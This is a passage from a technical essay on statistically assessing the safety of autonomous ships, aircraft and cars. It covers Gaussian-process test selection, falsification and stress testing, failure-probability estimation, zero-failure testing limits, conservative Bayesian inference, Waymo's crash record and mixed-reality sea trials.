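The Gaussian process predicts a score of 71 at 25 knots, which is a little odd because the score fell by 100 between 10 and 20 knots, and a straight line through those two tests would reach +10 at 25. The prediction is higher because it moves back towards the initial guess of 100 where there is no data. An optimistic initial guess can therefore hide a decline at the edge of the tested range.

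The table is also based on the assumption that repeating a test would give the same score. If gusts or sensor noise change the result from run to run, the assessor adds their variance to the calculation. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 50, the estimated average score at 10 knots after the first test alone would be 148, with a standard deviation of 45. The chance that the next run at 10 knots fails would be about 1.4%, although the only run at that speed had passed comfortably.

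### Letting the model choose the next test

The most useful place for a third test is 25 knots, where the band reaches furthest below zero. Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, made this kind of choice automatic. The team, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and DNV, wrote the requirements for a ship in signal temporal logic and let a computer run the tests:

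1. Simulate an encounter.
2. Calculate its robustness score.
3. Update the Gaussian process with the new score.
4. Choose the next encounter where the predicted score is low or the model is uncertain, and repeat.
5. Stop when a run violates the requirement, or when the model has covered every combination of the chosen parameters to the desired confidence.

Torben and colleagues tried this method on the collision-avoidance system of a small high-speed vessel, which was required to keep a safe distance, complete its mission and obey the COLREGs. In some cases the method reached the desired confidence in a feasible time. In others it found violations that they believe would have been difficult to find by hand or by brute force.

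The procedure's result is easier to trust when it stops at a failure than when it stops because the model's confidence is high. If the third test in the example scored −30, anyone could replay the run and watch the ship pass at 470 metres. They could accept the failure without trusting the surrogate model that helped to find it. A conclusion based on the model's confidence, however, depends on the model being accurate. Torben and colleagues call this outcome verification, but it is a statistical judgement, much weaker than a formal proof.

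### How far to trust the error band

The formula for the variance contains the positions of the tests but not their scores. Four tests at 5, 10, 15 and 20 knots give a band of the same width whether the scores are nearly equal or jump about, unless the assessor uses them to revise the kernel. The choice of kernel, on the other hand, changes the band a great deal. This is the 95% band at 12.5 knots after those four tests:

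| Assumed relation between scores | Band around the prediction |
|---|---|
| Smooth kernel, length scale 5 knots | ±20 metres |
| Smooth kernel, length scale 2 knots | ±150 metres |
| Rough kernel, exp(−*d*/ℓ), length scale 5 knots | ±130 metres |

An assessor who predicts a score of +100 could stop testing around 12.5 knots under the first assumption but not under the other two. Software can estimate the length scale from the scores, but four scores are too few to estimate it reliably, and if all four lie on a smooth stretch, the estimate will be too long. A cautious assessor would also report the result under a rougher kernel.

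Suppose the ship's software slows down for crossing ships travelling below 12 knots and turns to starboard for those above 13. In between, it switches back and forth and does neither in time, so the true score at 12.5 knots is −40. The software still passes all four tests. With the smooth kernel, the model predicts a score near +100 at 12.5 knots with a standard deviation of 10, which makes failure look practically impossible. Adaptive selection makes this worse because it runs later tests in conditions that look more dangerous.

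Such jumps are likely in ships because navigation systems can be sensitive to small changes in another ship's position or speed. The rules also change abruptly, for example at the boundary between a head-on meeting and a crossing, so the score may jump even if the ship behaves the same way on both sides of that boundary.

If the assessor knows where a jump is, they can fit a separate model on each side. Faults also need separate models, because no condition lies halfway between a healthy aircraft and one with a jammed aileron. For jumps in unknown places, *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) divides the space of conditions into regions during testing and fits a Gaussian process to each. The algorithm provisionally classes a region as passing if the whole band there lies above zero, and as failing if the whole band lies below zero. It splits the regions it cannot yet class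 and tests them further. This copes much better with a jump between two broad regions, but it can still miss a narrow strip of failures inside a region classed as passing if no test has sampled the strip.

The number of parameters is another limit. Five speeds cover the range from 5 to 25 knots at intervals of one length scale. A single crossing ship has four parameters (two for its starting position, plus its course and speed), which require 625 tests at the same spacing, and a second ship raises that to 390,625. Choosing tests adaptively avoids many of these tests, but this relies on the same assumption of smoothness. The computing time for a standard Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of tests, so doubling the tests makes each update about eight times slower.

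A stated confidence can also refer either to each point separately or to all points together. When a model gives every point at least a 99% chance of passing, the chance that they all pass can be much lower. If the space contains 100 regions with independent results, and each has a 1% chance of containing a failure, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. A regulator should ask which meaning the assessor intends.

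A simple safeguard is to keep some randomly chosen runs out of the model and count how many of their scores fall inside the predicted 95% bands. If far fewer than 95% do, the kernel is wrong. These runs also bound the share of the space where the system fails, without assuming smoothness. If failures occupy 1% of the space, 100 random runs will miss them all with probability 37%, and 300 with probability 5%.

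### Searching for any failure

A developer who wants to repair a system may only need to find a condition in which it violates a requirement, rather than estimate its behaviour in all conditions. The search for such a condition is called falsification. An optimiser runs a simulation, computes the robustness score, and changes the conditions to try to lower it. It repeats this until the score drops below zero, which indicates a violation, or until it reaches a set limit on computation.

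*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2026) applies falsification to ships whose steering software had learned by trial and error. In each simulated encounter, which lasted up to 20 minutes, the ship under test had to give way to another ship. The optimiser chose the other ship's acceleration and turning at each of 80 time steps. That is 160 numbers, far too many for a map. It could evaluate up to 320 sequences per encounter. The other ship had to follow the rules too, so it could not cause a violation by misbehaving.

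A ship that never meets another obeys the encounter rules by default, so the optimiser first brought the ships into an encounter to which a rule applied, and only then tried to provoke a violation. The requirement also combined distances, angles and speeds, so Müller and colleagues converted them all to time by dividing each margin by the fastest rate at which that quantity could change. A margin of 300 metres counts as 20 seconds at the top speed of 15 metres per second, and a shortfall of 20 degrees in a turn counts as about 23 seconds. Pedersen and colleagues cap their scores at 1, which is fine for judging a run but unhelpful for a search, because every comfortable pass gets the same score and the optimiser has no information about which changes would bring the ships closer to a violation.

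Müller and colleagues first trained software on random encounters, as a baseline. They then tested it on 10,000 random encounters and 10,000 that the search had produced while training other versions:

| Result for the baseline software | Random encounters | Encounters from the search |
|---|---|---|
| A give-way rule applied | 21.0% | 66.1% |
| Obeyed the rules, all encounters | 95.7% | 57.6% |
| Obeyed the rules when one applied | 78.3% | 35.9% |

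The same software obeyed the rules 96%, 78% or 36% of the time, depending on the set of encounters and whether empty ones counted. None of these figures is a probability of mission success, because neither set of encounters matches the frequencies of real traffic. The 96% figure is the most misleading, because most of the encounters behind it never required the ship to give way.

Software trained on encounters from the search obeyed the rules more often than the baseline. When a rule applied, it obeyed in at least 89% of the random encounters and at least 72% of the difficult ones. The improvement in the random encounters is more convincing, because that set favoured the baseline, while the difficult set favoured the new software, which had trained on similar encounters. However, the newer versions reached their destination in only 44 to 47% of random encounters, compared with 75% for the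 baseline, and an assessor who measured only obedience to the rules would have missed this decline.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, because an optimiser that is free to choose anything can find failures that nobody needs to fix, such as a collision that requires three other captains to act absurdly at once. The software learns to choose disturbances one step at a time, as in a game, and favours plausible ones. Suppose one collision requires a single turn that one captain in 1,000 would make, and another requires three independent choices, each of which one captain in 20 would make. The second has a probability of 1 in 8,000, so the search should report the first.

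Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) used the method to find the most likely near mid-air collisions for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. A variant searches for situations in which a system does worse than a baseline, so developers can use it to check whether a new version has lost an old ability. *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries* (Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel) applies stress testing to an autonomous ferry's collision avoidance.

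Stress testing doesn't require access to the ship's code. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, connected separate simulation models of a ship's parts. Each part's supplier can deliver its model in compiled form. The software that directed the other ships had access only to what these models passed to one another, so the team gave it a memory of earlier observations to help it infer the rest. They rewarded it for bringing several target ships onto an intercepting path and discouraged abrupt changes of course. They report that the trained software worked across different encounters and remained effective after they replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version, which is useful to an assessor who has to test every update.

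The most likely failure can still account for a small part of the risk. For example, the most likely sequence of events leading to a ship's collision might have a probability of 1 in 1,000, while 500 other sequences each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. If no two can happen together, those 500 add up to 5%, which is 50 times the probability of the most likely one. Fixing only the most likely one would therefore barely make the ship safer.

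Pedrielli and colleagues ask what one can conclude when a search uses up its budget without finding a violation. That result alone does not establish how probable a violation is. The formula (*R* + 1)/(*N* + 2) does not apply to 320 passes from an optimiser, because each run depends on the ones before it and none is a random draw from the operating envelope. The 320 passes may be better evidence than 320 random ones if the optimiser is good at finding failures, or worse if it used most of its budget in one harmless region. One way to find out is to plant known faults in the software and see how often the search exposes them.

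Sitorus and colleagues describe safety validation as deeming a system safe if a finite search finds no failure or if the estimated probability of failure is below an acceptable threshold. A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence of safety than an estimate below the threshold, and a regulator should not accept it as a substitute.

### Estimating how much of the envelope fails

A surrogate model can help estimate the probability of failure because it makes a prediction for every condition, including those the search did not test. Pedrielli and colleagues use their regional models to estimate the share of the space that fails. This share equals the probability of failure only if every condition is equally likely. If the failures fill a small part of the space but occur in the most common weather, the share understates that probability. To estimate the probability of mission success,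 the assessor has to weight the prediction for each condition by how often that condition will occur.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, do this with a Gaussian process that needs only a pass or a fail from each run. It predicts a number between 0 and 1 for each condition, and the method counts a condition as failing if the number is at least 0.5. In each round it chooses three new runs:

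- one where the model is most uncertain;
- one on the predicted boundary between passing and failing;
- one at random from the predicted failures, with likely conditions chosen more often.

The first two choices also favour likely conditions at the start, but this preference fades so that the method eventually explores the rest.

For a system that always gives the same result under the same conditions, the last step is a weighted sum over a fine grid. If *p*(*x*) is the likelihood of condition *x*, and *g*(*x*) is 1 where the model predicts a failure and 0 elsewhere,

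P(failure) ≈ Σ *p*(*x*) *g*(*x*) / Σ *p*(*x*).

This is the same kind of sum that gave 0.76 for the surf-monitoring aircraft, but it covers 250,000 conditions instead of 15, and nearly all of them are untested.

Moss and colleagues tested the method on three artificial problems with known answers, using 999 runs each. They compared it with four ways of spreading the runs evenly or at random over the space, using the same Gaussian process throughout. On the first two problems, their estimates were within 1% of the true failure probability, while the alternatives were off by 26 to 58% on one and 17 to 27% on the other. On the third, their error was 0.1% and a plain grid's was 0.3%, so choosing the runs adaptively helped little.

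A smaller experiment, limited to 90 runs on a problem with two separate regions of failure, shows why the method needs all three kinds of run. When every run went to the predicted boundary, the estimate was wrong by 94%, as one would expect if the method found one region and kept tracing its edge without looking for the other. When every run went to the most uncertain place, the error was only 4.4%, but few runs found failures. Using all three kinds reduced the error to 3.6% and found about seven times as many failures, which matters to a developer who has to repair them.

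The main practical test used a neural network that detects runways in images from an aircraft's front camera. A flight simulator produced the images. Moss and colleagues varied the approach angle from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. They assumed that angles cluster around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree, and gave more weight to short distances, where detecting the runway matters most.

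The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 runs (57%) because the method favoured conditions likely to cause failure. After weighting the runs to correct for this, the estimated failure probability was 0.58%. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs. Drawing 999 conditions at random would have produced about six failures, enough for a rough estimate of the rate but too few to show which conditions lead to failure.

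Nobody knows the true rate for this network, so the good results on artificial problems are the main reason to trust the 0.58%. Estimating a rate of that size from random runs, with a standard error of a tenth of its value, would take about 17,000 runs. That is a lot for a slow simulator, but doing it once would be a worthwhile check on the method. The 0.58% also depends on the assumed angles and distances. Moss and colleagues stress that flight data would give more realistic ones, and an assessor who obtained such data could recalculate the rate without new runs. The new estimate would be least reliable if conditions assumed to be rare turned out to be common in the flight data, because the method would have tested them less thoroughly.

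Two parameters are also very few. Moss and colleagues suggest adding weather, time of day, the aircraft's roll angle and different runways. With six parameters, a grid with 500 values for each would have more than 10¹⁶ points, too many for the simple sum to be practical. They would need to sample the conditions instead, and the Gaussian process would need many more runs to predict well.

A certification authority also has to check what the probability refers to. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, place this kind of estimate within the usual process for aircraft, in which engineers decide how serious each failure would be and then set a maximum probability for it. In their illustrative analysis, failing to detect the runway may happen at most once in 10,000 approaches. The estimate of 0.58% is 58 times as high,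 but it is the probability of a miss in one picture from one position, and an approach produces many pictures. A network that misses the runway at 4 miles but detects it a moment later may still be adequate, while one that usually fails several times in a row is not. To compare the estimate with the limit, the assessor would have to simulate whole approaches and decide how long the runway may go undetected before the approach counts as a failure.

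## Showing that dangerous failures are rare

The runway detector in the last example is allowed to miss the runway at most once in 10,000 approaches. If an improved version completed 1,000 simulated approaches without a miss, that would still be far from enough evidence to show that it meets this requirement.

### The 3/N limit

If each mission fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *N* missions all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*N*. As in the earlier calculation for 100 runs, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small,

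(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*.

A clean record over 1,000 approaches therefore supports an upper limit of 3 failures in 1,000, which is 30 times the target of 1 in 10,000. Supporting the target takes about 30,000 missions without a failure. A simulator that takes five minutes per mission would need 104 days to run them, and a ferry making one crossing a day would need 82 years.

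When one of *N* missions fails, the assessor uses the chance of seeing at most one failure, which is roughly e^(−*Np*)(1 + *Np*) if each mission fails with probability *p*. This chance falls to 5% when *Np* is 4.74, so showing with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 missions. With two failures, it takes about 63,000.

The tester has to choose between these plans in advance. A system that averages one failure per 10,000 missions has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-mission test. If the tester extends the test to 47,000 missions after one failure, that chance rises to about 7.6%, and each further extension raises it again.

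The test is also difficult for good systems to pass. A system that fails once in 20,000 missions fails half as often as the limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 missions without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would have to fail no more than about once in 285,000 missions.

### Several behaviours and many conditions

The same 30,000 missions can test every behaviour at once if a mission counts as a success only when every index stayed in range. Separate tests are much less efficient. If each of six indices had its own run of 30,000 missions without a breach, the six upper limits on the failure rate would add up to 6 in 10,000 for a failure of any kind. In practice, a regulator will tolerate some breaches more readily than others, and the behaviour with the lowest tolerated failure rate determines how long the test must be.

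The number of conditions does not affect the 3/*N* limit if the tester draws missions at random according to how often each condition occurs, but the limit then applies only to the average failure rate over the operating envelope. In 30,000 random flights, the surf-monitoring aircraft would meet a right-elevator fault in a 20-knot wind about 325 times, which supports a limit of only about 0.9% for that combination. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each of the 360 conditions in the earlier example, a tester would need 10.8 million runs, which would take 103 years at five minutes each.

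Spreading the runs equally over the conditions weakens the claim about the average failure probability, just as it widened the interval for the aircraft. If all 1,500 of the aircraft's simulated flights had succeeded, the 95% upper limit on that probability would have been about 1.4%, compared with 0.2% for 1,500 flights drawn at random.

### The limits of testing

Civil aviation sets much stricter limits, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the limit is not excessive.

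In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test for a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. A system that reliable fails about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they tested a single copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies. A failure-free test that met the 3/*N* rule would take three times as long.

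Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could repair each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear at ten inputs a second. The approach is more practical for systems that receive inputs rarely in service but can process test inputs quickly. A system that gets one input a day in service and ten a second on test would need only 1.3 years. This exception doesn't cover flight control, and it wouldn't cover most software that steers a vehicle.

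Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem through prediction. If a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. An assessor would have to observe a billion hours without failure to have the same confidence in the next billion.

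Littlewood and Strigini found no evidence besides testing that was strong enough to show that dangerous failures are rare enough. If a development method has produced ten good systems in ten attempts, the probability that the next one is good is only 11/12. Separately written programs that vote on each decision do better than one program, but they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof about a system holds only within the model it uses. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who is very confident in a system after a feasible amount of testing must have been very confident in it beforehand.

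The best-known version of this calculation for road vehicles came in 2016, when Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, which follows from the 3/*N* rule. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

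A more useful claim takes more driving. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing that they were safer at all, or 11 billion to have an 80% chance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars were no worse than human drivers on that measure.

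*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the billion-mile estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The error is small for RAND's 5 billion miles, because one would expect 43 deaths over that distance, but it matters for much safer cars. For cars with 90% fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula behind the 11-billion-mile figure gives about 70 million miles, which must be too low because even a record with no deaths has to reach 275 million.

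### Testing the rare conditions more often

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test than in service, then corrects for this when calculating the result. Suppose a ship loses its radar on one mission in 1,000, fails on 5% of those missions, and never fails otherwise. Its failure probability is 1 in 20,000 per mission. In 30,000 random missions, the ship would lose its radar about 30 times and fail once or twice.

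The tester instead runs 2,000 missions and switches off the radar in half of them. Each failure with the radar off receives a weight equal to the real frequency of the condition divided by its frequency in the test, or 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 50 missions fail, the estimate is

50 × 0.002/2,000 = 0.00005,

or 1 in 20,000, with a standard error of about 14% of that value. Random missions would have needed about a million runs for the same precision.

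The saving depends on the assumption that the ship hardly ever fails when its radar works, and the test provides little evidence for this. One failure in the 1,000 ordinary missions would have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and add 0.001 to the estimate, 20 times its original value. By the 3/*N* rule, 1,000 clean missions are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3% in ordinary conditions. Importance sampling is therefore very good at measuring a danger the tester already knows about, but it can't rule out unknown dangers without many more runs.

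The estimate also depends on how often the radar really fails. It would triple if the radar failed on three missions in 1,000. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that methods for speeding up tests of rare events typically need inputs such as fully specified prior beliefs, detailed failure records or validated simulation models.

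### Combining limited prior confidence with a clean record

An assessor often knows something relevant before the test, for example that a simple emergency braking system, separate from the driving software, has passed thorough verification. A Bayesian calculation can take this into account, but an ordinary prior has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify so much detail.

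Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial specification of the prior. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an ambitious target ε, and a lower bound on that probability. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

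For a clean record, this worst prior has only two points. It puts probability θ at ε, the worst value that still meets the target, and the rest just above the limit *L* that the assessor wants to support. After *n* missions without a failure, the confidence that the failure probability is no higher than *L* is at least

θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *L*)^*n*].

With a target of 1 in a million and a limit of 1 in 10,000, reaching 95% confidence takes the following number of missions:

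| Confidence before the test that the target is met | Failure-free missions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52,000 |
| 50% | 30,000 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts 50% confident needs about as many missions as the 3/*N* rule requires, while one who starts 95% confident needs no test. A regulator should therefore examine the source of that initial confidence as closely as the test results. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved free of dangerous faults after long use, but new kinds of system will have few such predecessors. The method also assumes that failures are independent from one mile or mission to the next, and it cannot support any limit stricter than the target, however long the test.

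For RAND's question about deaths, Zhao and colleagues set a target death rate one-hundredth that of human drivers. If assessors are 90% confident before testing that the car meets this target, 69 million miles without a death are enough, compared with RAND's 275 million. If they are only 10% confident, they need 476 million.

After one death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of about 4 deaths per billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence, while a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion. In that case, the worst prior puts its favourable 90% at the lowest rate allowed, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death would be almost impossible at that rate, so it counts heavily against the favourable belief, and restoring that belief takes many miles without a death.

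Assessments meant to be conservative can still be too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues show that this can happen when a prior chosen to give the worst average failure rate is used to judge whether the rate lies below a limit. A safety monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should, but some logs record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors can also reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs, even when they use them in a way meant to be conservative.

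### Near misses and other precursors

Near misses are much more common than accidents, so an assessor can count them sooner. If there is one collision for every 1,000 near misses, a ship with 30 near misses a year can expect 0.03 collisions a year, or about one every 33 years. The assessor could make this estimate from a single year's records.

But the ratio of 1 collision per 1,000 near misses has to be estimated, which takes several collisions and therefore several thousand near misses, presumably from ships with human crews. An autonomous ship may have a different ratio. Many near misses on crewed ships end well because someone notices the other vessel and turns hard at the last moment. Software that either detects another vessel early or never detects it could have very few near misses, but a much larger share of them could end in collisions.

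In road testing, the usual precursor is a disengagement, when a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues argue that disengagements are a poor measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over because the ride is uncomfortable, and sometimes a danger passes by luck without the driver or the car noticing it. As the software improves, drivers may also pay less attention and miss more moments when they should take over. A company can improve its disengagement rate without making its cars safer.

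Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted growth models to 51 months of disengagements by Waymo cars. They consider forecasts from these models useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe. A forecast made just after an update assumes that the trend has continued, even though the update might have made the car worse.

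### Waymo's driving record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Kalra and Paddock had called almost exactly that distance impossible to drive before such cars went on sale. Waymo drove those miles with paying passengers, so the evidence accumulated as the service expanded.

Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance:

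| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages and its figures for crashes avoided. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals that treat the human benchmark as known. Waymo plots its own intervals using related methods. All three reductions are far too large to be due to chance, but their size varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, regardless of which vehicle was at fault.

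The human benchmark uses police reports and mileage from the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human figure for all injuries to allow for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, used the same approach for Waymo's first 56.7 million miles.

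Waymo's researchers carried out that study, so an outside comparison is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human-driven miles and found that the driverless cars' crash rate was 68% lower. The institute's researchers first had to decide which crashes a human driver would have reported to the police, and a stricter or looser rule would have changed the result. They kept only 22% of the 736 crashes in their data, which included other companies' vehicles.

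Some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete, as the journalist Andrew Hawkins reported when the total stood at 170 million miles. Several gaps are visible in Waymo's own account:

- A crash counts as serious only if a police report confirms it, and Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Five more serious crashes would cut the reduction from 95% to 86%.
- The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone.
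- The benchmark does not allow for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.
- None of the cities has much snow.
- Staff can advise a car remotely when it is unsure, so the record describes the cars and these people together.

None of these gaps seems large enough to account for an 82% reduction in injury crashes, but they do limit where the result applies.

Deaths are still too rare for a comparison. Waymo doesn't report them separately and says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that it was no worse. Some cities also have too few serious injuries for a comparison. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over Waymo's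 mileage, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), and Waymo had none. By the end of June the expected number had risen to about 1.9, but a fleet no better than human drivers would still have had a 15% chance of no serious crashes.

The record also shows that a precursor can mislead. In the human benchmark, 58 of 1,024 injury crashes (5.7%) are serious. Applying that share to Waymo's 183 injury crashes predicts about ten serious ones, but there were three. The human ratio overestimated the number of serious crashes here, but it could underestimate the number for another system.

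### How updates weaken the evidence

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them by release would leave too few crashes in each group. The 95% reduction is therefore an average over many versions, and the current version may be better or worse. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do.

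Recent miles are more relevant, and Waymo drove nearly a fifth of the whole record in the three months after the end of March, when its total was about 220.6 million miles. The number of serious crashes appears to have stayed at three, while human drivers would have had about eight more over the same distance. If the fleet were no safer than human drivers, the chance of no new serious crashes in that quarter would be about 1 in 3,000. This is strong evidence that the versions in use that spring were still much safer than human drivers, unless police reports that had not yet arrived add to the count.

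If a new version of Waymo's driving system covers about 4 million miles a week, three and a half weeks without a serious crash could support the claim that its serious-crash rate is below the human benchmark. The same claim about deaths would need about 69 weeks without a death, and Waymo would probably have replaced that version by then.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an old record is worth after an update. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, which was enough to show that it was no worse than human drivers. The number of clean miles that the new version then needs depends on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one:

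| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met a very ambitious target, but has only a weaker belief about how the new version compares with the old. An assessor who could justify the same 90% confidence in the new version directly would do better to start again, which would take 69 million miles. Otherwise, the most useful step is to find evidence that the update did no harm, for example by repeating every earlier test in simulation.

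A developer can also limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a few vehicles first. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues in which each stage of a rollout has to support a prediction about the next. Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why the stages should grow gradually. After a million clean miles, and with no other evidence, the probability that the next 100,000 miles will also be clean is 0.91, but for the next ten million miles it is only 0.09.

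## Carrying results from simulation over to real operation

In simulated flights, the surf-monitoring aircraft stayed within 5 metres of its path with probability 0.76 (interval roughly 0.72 to 0.80). The real aircraft will do as well only if the simulated gusts, servos and sensors behave like real ones, and the calculation does not measure whether they do.

Running more simulations doesn't correct an error in the simulator. Suppose a ship completes 95% of its simulated missions but would complete only 89% of real ones, because the simulated radar detects small boats too easily. The 95% interval for the completion rate is 94.6 to 95.4% after 10,000 runs and 94.96 to 95.04% after a million. Random variation averages out over many runs, but the radar error is present in all of them, so the interval narrows around the wrong number.

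### Five levels of realism

An assessor can reduce the simulator's error by replacing simulated parts with real ones. Pedersen, Glomsrud and colleagues (2020), in *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems*, list what a simulated test of a ship needs: mathematical models of the ship and of all its sensors and actuators, and a virtual world with weather, geography and other traffic. Any of these models can be wrong. Each level in this table replaces more of them:

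| Level | What is real | Errors it newly exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated software | Nothing | Mistakes in the decision rules, such as turning the wrong way |
| Real software | The program that will go to sea | Coding mistakes and wrong settings |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Also the control computer | Late decisions, overloaded processors, faulty connections |
| Mixed real and simulated vessels | Also the ship, its engines, steering and position sensors | Sluggish steering, sensor noise, effects of wind and current |
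| Sea or road trial | Everything | Missed and false detections, unexpected conduct by other people |

The first two levels are cheap because, unlike hardware-in-the-loop testing, they do not need a real control computer for every copy of the control system. DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* describes a fishing vessel project in which the control system and the simulated ship both ran in the cloud. Testers could start many copies of the control system at once and connect each to its own simulation.

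Repeating one encounter at two levels also helps locate a fault. If the software avoids a ferry when run in the cloud but hits it when run on the real control computer, the fault is probably in the timing or the connections rather than the decision rules.

A sea trial is the most realistic test, but it excludes the encounters that matter most. Two crewed ships cannot be allowed to come within seconds of colliding, so the crew has to break off before anyone learns whether the software would have turned in time. In *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels*, Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel of the German Aerospace Center avoided this problem by sending a real vessel to meet a simulated one. They installed a market-ready steering system with collision avoidance on a test vessel. While the system steered the vessel on the water, an onboard simulator supplied it with radar tracks and AIS reports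 of the oncoming simulated ship.

When the simulated ship held its course, the system began to turn away, went back towards its route before the danger had passed, then turned away again and made a full circle. The team stopped this test early because the vessel was nearing port structures, which the system had no means of avoiding. In a second encounter, the simulated ship obeyed the collision regulations and turned to starboard. The system kept returning to its route, which created a new head-on meeting, and it made two full circles before the other ship had passed. Piotrowski and colleagues concluded that the system did not follow the regulations.

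The test set-up probably did not cause this behaviour. The simulator received the vessel's position about 0.27 seconds late, and the error in position averaged 34 centimetres and rarely exceeded 2.4 metres. The vessel wandered up to 5 metres either side of its route even when it had nothing to avoid. The published turning rates of nearly 350 degrees per second do look wrong, because no ship can turn that fast. They could come from a program subtracting one heading from the next as the vessel passes through north, where the heading jumps from 359 degrees to 0. Even if these rates are wrong, the recorded tracks still show the vessel circling.

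Two encounters are enough to show that the fault exists, but they give little idea of how often it would occur. The paper reports no purely simulated runs of the same system, so the fault might have appeared in simulation alone. Because the simulator supplied finished radar tracks, the test could not show whether the vessel's own radar would have detected an oncoming ship.

### Validating a simulator for one behaviour

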